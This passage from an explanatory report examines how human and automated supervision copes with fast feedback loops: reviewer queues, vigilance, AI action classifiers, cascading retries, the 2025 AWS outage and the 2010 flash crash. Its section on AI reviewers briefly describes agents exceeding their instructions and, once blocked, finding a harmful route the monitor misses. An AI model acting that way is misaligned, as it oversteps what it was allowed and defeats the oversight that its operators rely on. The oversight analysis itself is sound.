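A case may also have to wait for the supervisor's attention, and this wait adds to the decision stage. Take the textbook queue mentioned earlier, with handling times that also vary randomly, and let λ be the average rate at which cases arrive and μ the average rate at which one reviewer can handle them. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

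1/(μ − λ).

If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and 5 arrive per hour, each case takes 12 minutes on average, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive per hour, each takes two hours. The load has not quite doubled, but the delay is ten times as long. The reviewer has spare capacity for only half a case per hour, so a backlog from a busy spell takes a long time to clear.

These are long-run averages. A queue that starts empty every morning won't reach the two-hour average in one shift, because at this load it takes days to build up. A short overload is also less damaging than the formula implies. If 12 cases arrive per hour for eight hours, the backlog grows by two cases an hour, and the last case waits about an hour and a half.

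The average time to resolve a case understates the danger if harm accelerates while the case waits. Suppose 5 cases arrive per hour and the harm from an unresolved case doubles every 10 minutes. In the average time of 12 minutes, the harm would grow to 2.3 times its starting value. But some cases take much longer and do most of the damage, so the average harm in this model is about six times the starting value. Above roughly 5.8 arrivals per hour, the calculated average becomes infinite, even though the reviewer is still free about two-fifths of the time. Real harm has a ceiling, so in practice an infinite average means that a few very late cases account for most of the total.

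Adding reviewers can shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on how they are arranged. At 9.5 arrivals per hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue cuts the average time to a decision from two hours to less than eight minutes. If the second reviewer has to approve every case after the first, each stage averages two hours and the total is four. The second approval may catch errors the first missed, but a fault that continues until the decision is made has twice as long to do harm.

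Supervisors can also shorten the queue by checking less thoroughly. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each case instead of six, the average time from arrival to decision at 9.5 arrivals an hour falls from two hours to under six minutes. If this raises the share of errors missed from 10% to 20%, that level's amplification factor doubles. Overload can therefore cause missed errors without a visible backlog.

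### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a formula for the largest useful fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) as how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The fan-out is then

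NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can serve ten, because the other nine work while the operator attends to one. The same calculation can give a rough limit for AI agents. If agents work for 45 seconds at a time, the median turn in Claude Code, and a user needs 15 seconds to check each result, one user can keep four agents busy. If they work for 45 minutes and need a five-minute check, the user can keep ten busy. But the higher number comes from leaving each agent alone for longer, so a fault can also run for longer.

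The formula assumes that no two robots need help at once. If requests come at random times, ten robots with the same averages sometimes need help together, and each is out of action for about three minutes per request instead of one. On average only 7.5 are working at any moment, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the time. With twenty robots, each request takes a robot out of action for about eleven minutes, and the average number working rises only to nine. Doubling the number of robots almost quadruples the delay. Beyond that, each extra robot adds only about a minute, because a robot that is waiting for help can't make another request. The delay is not limited in this way if the machines carry on with a faulty task while they wait.

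Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They counted the time a drone waits while the operator works out what it needs, while it queues behind other drones, and before the operator notices that it needs help. In their simulation, these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest part came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator intervened only in exceptional cases, the predicted number fell by 36%.

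In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people control 4, 8 or 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots, choosing the robots' paths and operating their cameras to look for victims. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but declined from 8 to 12. Workload rose with each increase, and the results per robot fell. This limit on the number of robots applies to people who steer them directly, and more automation should raise it. Cummings and Mitchell's result suggests that the limit would still be lower than the simple formula implies, because someone who rarely intervenes has to rebuild an understanding of the situation each time.

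### Attention, trust and routine approval

The queue and fan-out formulas assume that a supervisor who looks at a problem will recognise it, but long periods of uneventful monitoring make this less likely. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and report the rare double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

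People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a reviewer behaves the same way, making an agent more reliable also makes its remaining errors harder to catch. More reliability is still worth having. In the experiment, making tools fifty times rarer cut the share of all images with a missed tool from 3.5% to 0.3%, about a twelvefold drop.

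Part of that effect may arise because people who mostly answer "nothing there" press the button before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. A supervisor who approves a long series of harmless requests could make the same kind of mistake, and a short period for withdrawing approvals might catch some of these mistakes.

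The conference presentation *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019) distinguishes two further problems caused by trust in the machine. Automation complacency occurs when operators assume that a system is infallible and stop actively monitoring it. Automation bias occurs when they trust it so much that they ignore other information, including what they can see for themselves.

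Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, as a supervisor of several inner loops normally does.

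In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had a computer aid with people who had only the instruments. People without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while people with it responded correctly to only 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students in a simulation, and trained operators may do better, but the comparison shows that an added check can make people miss more problems if they come to rely on it.

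Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests to run a test or edit a file may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It does show that they rarely have reason to refuse, and people in the experiments on rare items missed the most when those items seldom appeared.

### Sampling, triage and AI reviewers

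A supervisor can check a sample of cases instead of all of them. If 9.5 cases arrive per hour and the reviewer checks a random fifth, the average time for a checked case to get through review falls from two hours to about seven minutes. Sampling works well against frequent faults. If every case has the same defect, the first to be checked is, on average, the fifth. But a fault that affects one case in a hundred would take an average of 500 cases to appear in the sample, or more than two days at this rate. A single harmful action has an 80% chance of escaping review, and a check after the fact can't undo a payment or recover deleted data.

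Triage directs attention to the cases that look most dangerous. If the reviewer in the same queue always takes the most urgent fifth of cases first, even interrupting other work, urgent cases take about seven minutes on average, but the rest take nearly two and a half hours. Triage changes the order of the work without reducing it, so a dangerous case labeled as routine waits longer than it would have without triage. Labels based on known kinds of failure are also least reliable for new kinds. At Knight, the e-mails that named the faulty function went unread because nobody had classified them as alerts.

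An AI reviewer can examine every action within seconds and doesn't lose concentration after half an hour. In a test, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. It would have stopped the other 83% before they happened, which neither sampling nor a tired user is likely to match. The actions it missed would have gone ahead without human review, and a similar second model would probably miss many of them too.

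Even a low rate of false alarms can overload the people behind an AI reviewer. If 0.4% of actions caused false alarms, and each alarm went to a person who can handle 10 an hour, 2,500 actions an hour would fill that person's time. A team of 1,000 agents taking one action a minute each would cause 240 false alarms an hour, enough to keep 24 people continuously busy. Designers can avoid this by sending blocked actions back to the agent and asking it to find another way, so that a person is needed only after repeated refusals. But the agent may then find a harmful way that the reviewer misses.

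AI reviewers also differ in how much of the intervention delay they remove. A reviewer that can only raise an alarm speeds up detection, but the alarm still has to wait for a human. If the reviewer can also block an action or stop the agent, it removes that wait too, but it may halt sound work. Faster detection alone would have helped Knight little after the market opened, because its staff noticed at once that its positions were growing but took most of an hour to stop the growth.

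## Automatic retries and repairs that multiply a failure

Automatic recovery removes the wait for a human supervisor. In cloud computing, programs retry failed calls, monitoring software takes faulty servers out of use, and management software starts replacements, often within seconds. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that these outer loops prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, though they give no figure. In the remaining cases, recovery can multiply the failure or keep it going.

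### Three tries at five levels

Many calls between programs fail for a temporary reason, such as a lost message, and succeed on the second try. But when several nested levels all retry the same failure, the attempts multiply. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of a customer's request that passes through five levels of services, the last of which queries a database. If the database fails and every level tries three times, the lowest level sends three queries and reports a failure. The level above then calls it twice more, which brings the total to nine queries. By the top level, one request has produced 3^5 = 243 queries.

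Each call sets off three at the level below, so the load grows exponentially with nesting depth, and ten levels would produce 59,049 queries. The total also rises with the number of tries per level. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, three levels with four tries each produce 64 calls.

These totals apply only if every query fails. If each query instead fails independently with probability p, five nested levels produce up to 243 tries in a row, and the average number of queries per request is (1 − p^243)/(1 − p).

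| Queries that fail | Queries per request, one level retrying | Requests that fail, one level retrying | Queries per request, five levels retrying | Requests that fail, five levels retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 50% | 1.8 | 12.5% | 2 | Almost none |
| 90% | 2.7 | 73% | 10 | Almost none |
| 99% | 3.0 | 97% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% | 243 | 100% |

When failures are independent, nested retries allow almost every request to succeed and add little load unless most queries fail. But if the database fails because it is overloaded, each extra query makes the next one more likely to fail, which moves the system towards the conditions in the bottom row.

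Callers also stop waiting after a set time, which limits how many retries can be useful but doesn't always stop the work on them. Google describes a server that gives a second server 10 seconds to answer. The second server takes 8 seconds before it calls a third, which it gives 20 seconds. The third server can spend most of that time on a request that the first has already abandoned. Google recommends passing the remaining time, in this case 2 seconds, down with the call so that every server can stop when the original deadline passes.

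### Limits on retries

The simplest fix is to retry at only one level, which cuts the worst case from 243 queries to three. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends this for operations that use few resources, but warns that retrying at the top repeats the work of all the levels in between. Google's *Handling Overload* avoids this repetition by having only the level directly above the failure retry. If its retries fail, that level passes up the message "overloaded; don't retry", and the higher levels don't retry.

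A retry budget limits the share of calls that may be retries. Google allows three tries per request, which can still almost triple the load when a data centre rejects most of its traffic. It also lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which keeps the load to about 1.1 times the original.

| Rule | Worst-case load on the database |
|---|---|
| Three tries at each of five levels | 243 times |
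| Three tries at one level | 3 times |
| 10% budget at each of five levels | 1.6 times |
| 10% budget at one level | 1.1 times |

With a budget at every level, load still grows exponentially with depth, but each level multiplies it by only 1.1. Amazon uses a similar limit. A client can retry freely until it uses up a stock of tokens, and after that only at a fixed rate. AWS added this limit to its programming tools in 2016, and its *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota as part of the default mode. Amazon prefers the token limit to circuit breakers that stop all calls once errors pass a threshold, because it found that such breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery considerably.

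Backoff and random delay change when the tries arrive. With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, which gives the service time to recover. But if the fault persists and every request still gets its three tries, the same load arrives later. Random delay, or jitter, prevents the tries from arriving together. If 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and all wait ten seconds, the service receives 1,000 calls at once, but if each waits a random time of up to ten seconds, it receives about 100 per second.

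### Overload that outlasts its cause

A temporary fault can start an overload that continues after the fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) called this a metastable failure and described a common pattern in cases from years of running large systems, in which a trigger overloads the system and the system's response keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others already knew about the problem.

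Huang (2022) gives a simple example in slides for a conference talk. A service that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 700. A fault cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, proved that a system always recovers after the trigger ends if its normal load is below

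C/(w × v).

Here C is the normal capacity, w is the largest factor by which the system's response can multiply the load, and v is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If retries can double the load and leave the capacity unchanged, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second is safe below 500, so a load of 700 is risky. If five nested levels can multiply the load by 243, a database with the same capacity is safe only below about four. With a 10% retry budget at one level, the limit is about 909.

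A load above the limit makes collapse possible but not certain. Operators often accept the risk because staying below the limit wastes capacity. If a database can handle 300 requests per second and a cache answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Huang and colleagues tested how small a difference can separate recovery from collapse. They ran a database on three servers, with clients that waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. Then they temporarily cut the main server's processing power.

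| Cut in processing power | Duration of the cut | Normal load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 requests | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 requests | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients made about 20,000 attempts per second, of which only about 600 succeeded. Ending the fault one second later turned a short slowdown into an outage that was still going on when the experiment stopped after 500 seconds. The harm here jumps when the intervention delay passes a threshold, rather than growing smoothly with the delay as it did in the earlier examples. The threshold would be different for another system.

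A shorter queue can prevent this kind of collapse. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 5, from clients that gave up after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. They raised the load to 15 per second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still stuck half an hour later. With room for 35, it recovered, probably because a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before clients give up, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. The shorter queue does reject more requests at first.

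Once servers have started to crash, the load may have to fall far below normal before they recover. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second but starts to crash at 11,000. Returning to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes, because the few servers still working receive all the traffic. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

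Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to Huang's slides, to find out how common these failures are. They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden software bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Engineers had to reduce the load to end over half of the failures.

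The survey doesn't measure how often metastable failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, and many reports left out details the researchers needed. Retries aren't the only cause of these failures. During a load test at Twitter, a long queue filled the service's memory, and clearing the memory took processing time away from requests, which made the queue longer. The share of successful requests kept falling even after operators returned the load to its pre-test level, and recovered only when they restarted the service.

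### Two repair loops that undo each other's work

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom of an underlying fault, a cycle in which parts that would each recover on their own disturb one another as they try to recover. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. Whether the cycle causes a failure depends on the order in which the parts act.

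In their model of retries, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and clients retry every four steps. After a large enough surge, the server spends much of its time answering retries of requests it has already answered, so newer requests time out and produce more retries. Exponential backoff ends the failure without adding capacity or reducing the number of clients. Serving new requests before retries does the same and avoids the longer waits that come with backoff.

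A timing mismatch between two loops caused a reported incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they failed to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep commands took effect almost at once, but waking a server took longer because the system had to set up virtual machines. By the time the replacements were awake, the servers they were meant to help were asleep, so the replacements became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

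Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command by more than the wake-up time plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a signal, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. They proved that this manager recovers from any temporary series of crashes, assuming overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Engineers apply the same principle in cascade control by letting the inner loop respond before the outer loop makes another correction.

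### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a fault between two automated loops made one of AWS's main databases unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the failure then spread to other services. Programs find the database, DynamoDB, through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. An automated Planner regularly writes plans that set which addresses each name should lead to. Three independent programs called Enactors put the plans into effect, so that updates can continue if one of them fails. The addresses disappeared in five steps:

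1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to update the names one by one. Unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
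4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up that deleted plans much older than its own, including the old plan that was now in use. This removed all the addresses for that name.
5. Without an active plan, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new one.

The Enactors are inner loops and normally finish before their plans are out of date. The delayed one took so long that the Planner went through many cycles, which made the inner loop slower than the outer loop. The extra Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one but also made it possible for two of them to clash. This fits Perrow's warning that safeguards can create new kinds of accident.

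Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through leases that a manager renews every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it persisted after the original fault was gone.

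Once new virtual servers could start again, a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began using some of the new servers before their settings arrived. Health checks repeatedly failed and then passed, so automation kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays caused an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

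| Failure | Timing mismatch between loops | What people did (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB loses its addresses at 11:48 p.m. | An Enactor's update outlasted many planning cycles | Identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. |
| EC2 can't renew its leases | Renewals took longer than their time limit | Limited new work and began restarting managers at 4:14 a.m.; all leases were back by 5:28 a.m. |
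| Network settings arrive late | None; the backlog exceeded what the system could quickly process | Reduced the load; delays were back to normal by 10:36 a.m. |
| Health checks remove working capacity | Servers entered service before their settings arrived | Turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m. |

The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, but DynamoDB's addresses were missing for less than a fifth of that time. Engineers had no established procedure for the collapse of the leases and tried several measures before one worked. They ended the later failures by reducing work, clearing queues or turning off an automatic response. AWS doesn't report how much load the repeated renewals added, so nobody can calculate an amplification factor from its account.

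Some separations between the loops limited the damage. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy because they could run without the lease manager. Another safeguard failed. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond, but during the outage the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

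AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks, tests of the lease manager's recovery, and a rule that restricts incoming work based on queue length.

### AI agents that retry and AI agents on call

AI agents can repeat failed work at several levels. A software library may resend a failed call, a subagent may call the tool again, and an orchestrator may start a new subagent for the same task. With three tries at each level, one broken tool receives 27 calls. A retry budget in the library may not prevent this, because a call an agent makes after changing its plan looks like a new request. To apply one limit across all levels, the orchestrator would have to pass the remaining number of tries down with the task, as Google does with time limits.

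Agents can also do better than a fixed retry rule. In *OrchestraBench*, an agent whose tool failed did the calculation itself, which put no further load on the tool. But an agent may retry without limit, as the accounting agent did with its 15,000 calls. That was one agent repeating its own work, so the case is evidence of persistent retrying but not of exponential growth with nesting depth.

Repeating an action can cause harm even without overload. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that a call that times out may still have taken effect, and recommends designing such calls so that repeating them has no further effect. An orchestrator that replaces a stalled subagent needs the same protection. If the first subagent paid an invoice before it stalled, its replacement may pay it again.

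Replacing subagents too quickly could also reproduce the gaming platform's problem. Suppose a new subagent needs two minutes to read its files, and the orchestrator replaces any subagent that has been silent for one minute. None of them will get to the task, however many the orchestrator starts.

Some engineers want to put AI agents in charge of repairing failures in running services. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond first to alerts and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and agents to resolve many problems. He worries about a complex incident in which agents keep attempting repairs that make it worse. People who stepped in later would have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were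 still making more. This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage that happened this way.

In the AWS outage, engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DynamoDB's addresses and almost two more hours to restore them, and leases kept expiring in the meantime. An agent that found and repaired the fault sooner would have left fewer leases to renew and might have prevented the collapse. But after the collapse, an agent that responded to each failed renewal by ordering another would have made the queue longer.

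## Self-feeding cascades in automated trading

In electronic markets, trades can trigger more trades, much as failed calls to an overloaded service can trigger retries that keep it overloaded. One program's sale lowers a price, other programs react to the lower price, and their trades move it again. These programs usually belong to different firms, so each firm's risk limits cover only its own part of the chain.

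### The Hawkes process

Statisticians model such chains with the Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier events. The constant μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and φ(t − tᵢ) is what an event at time tᵢ still adds to the rate. The total that one event adds over time is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events it directly triggers.

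A cascade has a finite average size if n is below one, as with errors when the amplification factor is below one. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), gives this average as 1/(1 − n), including the first event. The average is 2 events at n = 0.5, 10 at n = 0.9 and 100 at n = 0.99. It grows faster as n rises, so increasing n by 0.05 adds only about 0.2 events at n = 0.5 but ten at n = 0.9.

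Most cascades are much shorter than the average. At a branching ratio of n = 0.9, 41% of outside events trigger nothing, and a few very long cascades raise the average to ten events. A market can therefore stay calm for a long time even when its branching ratio is high.

When each event directly triggers more than one other on average (n > 1), the average size of a cascade is not finite. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that in the standard model, activity then grows exponentially but stays finite over any limited period. If n is 1.2 and an event triggers others after one second on average, the rate of events eventually doubles about every 3.5 seconds. When n is exactly one, the expected rate grows linearly. In a real market, the growth ends when traders run out of money or positions to sell, when buyers return, or when someone halts trading.

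### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report, which centres on the E-mini, a CME-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

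Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time, the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier very large sale, the same group had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

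| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency traders and others buy, and the high-frequency traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these. They trade nearly 140,000 contracts in all, over a third of the volume, and the price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
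| 2:45:28 | The CME's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. Waiting buy orders are below 1% of their morning level. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |

The high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised volume without adding buyers who meant to keep them. The program's pace depended on volume, so it sold faster. High volume normally means a market can absorb a large sale, but part of this volume came from traders trying to get rid of what the program had sold them.

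In a simple model, suppose each contract the program sells leads to v contracts of trading in the next minute, and the program sells 0.09v more contracts in response. The feedback sustains itself only if this branching ratio, 0.09v, exceeds one, which means each sale must lead to more than eleven contracts of trading. The published totals don't separate this trading from what would have happened anyway, so we can't tell from them whether the loop passed that point. The feedback could also only make the program sell its 75,000 contracts sooner, not increase the number it sold.

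Selling sooner was harmful because long-term buyers did not arrive fast enough. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

The sell program was an inner loop under the fund's staff, who had chosen its volume target. The high-frequency programs were inner loops under their own firms' limits on how many shares or contracts they could hold. Neither side supervised the other, and each affected the other only through price and volume. The exchange was the only outer loop that covered both, and its safeguard acted within seconds.

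The fall then spread to individual shares, partly because of trading firms' own safeguards. Many firms' systems paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but many firms paused or withdrew at about the same time, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

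### Disputes over the cause

In its response to the report, CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller, whose 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. The seller made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Several traders were also unconvinced by the official account, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

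The CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are compatible with those in the regulators' report. It reached a different conclusion because it compared the sale with total volume, which counts a contract again every time it changes hands. The program was large compared with net selling. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, more than the gap of 30,000 between long-term sellers and buyers. If everyone else had traded the same way without it, long-term investors would have bought more than they sold. The program's low share of volume, under 5%, also fits its rule, because a target based on the previous minute falls behind when volume is rising quickly.

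In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually during the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but held few contracts at any time. The relationship between holdings and price changes stayed the same during the crash for these traders but changed for the slower market makers.

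Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the sale exceeded the market's capacity to hold contracts temporarily. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and they and the market makers together never held more than 6,000. Such limits protect each firm, but a firm that reaches its limit stops buying or starts to sell. By their account, the crash could have happened without a malfunction in any inner loop. However, the study doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of the study.

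Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) propose in *The flash crash* that the weak point was instead the arbitrage that links markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund that tracks the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund, so a seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in both. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this link broke down shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. When the gap was widest, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than the fund. The E-mini seller had to rely on buyers in its own market, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2–6% of the sale's value.

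They call their evidence suggestive. A broken link and a large sale could have made each other more damaging, but the two explanations call for different precautions. A price limit on the sell program would have slowed the sale, whereas a monitor that compares prices across exchanges might have given the seller a reason to stop.

### How close are markets to a branching ratio of one?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, made the first estimate of n for a financial market. They fitted a Hawkes process to about 24 million changes from 1998 to 2010 in the E-mini's mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. They estimated n separately in windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By the formula above,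 the total number of price changes caused by one outside event rose from about 1.4 to about four. They attributed the rise in n to algorithmic and high-frequency trading, which grew over the same years.

During the flash crash, the estimate of n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, equivalent to an increase from about 4 events to 20. It was already unusually high at around 2:30, roughly when the sell program started. On 27 April 2010, when prices fell by a similar amount after a cut in Greece's credit rating, n stayed in its normal range. Filimonov and Sornette suggested that n could help to forecast crashes, but two events are too few to determine how often a high n would be a false alarm.

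Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed the rise in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 but used two-month periods and let an event's influence fade much more slowly. Their estimates of n stayed close to one throughout. To explain the difference, they simulated markets in which n was always exactly one and only the fastest reactions became faster over the years. Analysing the simulated data with 30-minute windows and exponential fading produced a false rise in n like the one Filimonov and Sornette had reported, because in 1998 much of an event's influence arrived after the window had closed.

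On this view, automation made the feedback faster but not stronger. That would still be a problem for supervisors, because if a cascade has the same number of steps but takes a tenth of the time, an outer loop that takes as long as before to intervene will act after much more of the cascade has happened.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that changes in market conditions can make estimates of n far too high. They simulated events that never triggered one another, so the true n was zero, and varied only how often the events occurred. A standard fit still gave an n of about one. When news makes a quiet market busy, a model with a constant background rate can fit the busy period only if its events triggered one another. According to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video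 live chats* (2024), which reviews this literature, later studies that let the background rate vary over several months rejected the hypothesis that markets operate at n = 1.

However, the choice of background rate can determine the estimated branching ratio. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) finds that the amount of triggering within one second is stable whatever background the model uses. Clustering over minutes counts as triggering if the background changes slowly and as background if it changes quickly, and standard statistical criteria don't settle which is right. The paper concludes that the total branching ratio can't show whether a market is near the critical value of one.

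The true n may also change from minute to minute. Sornette simulated a process whose n was usually 0.65 but briefly rose to 1.35. A fit that assumed a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96. An estimate just below one can therefore come from a market whose n is usually well below one but sometimes briefly exceeds it.

These disagreements make a large difference to the predicted harm, because cascades average 4 events when n is 0.75 and 100 events when n is 0.99. A high n doesn't by itself mean that a crash is near, because these estimates count small and large price changes equally and don't distinguish rises from falls.

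### Price spikes too fast for people

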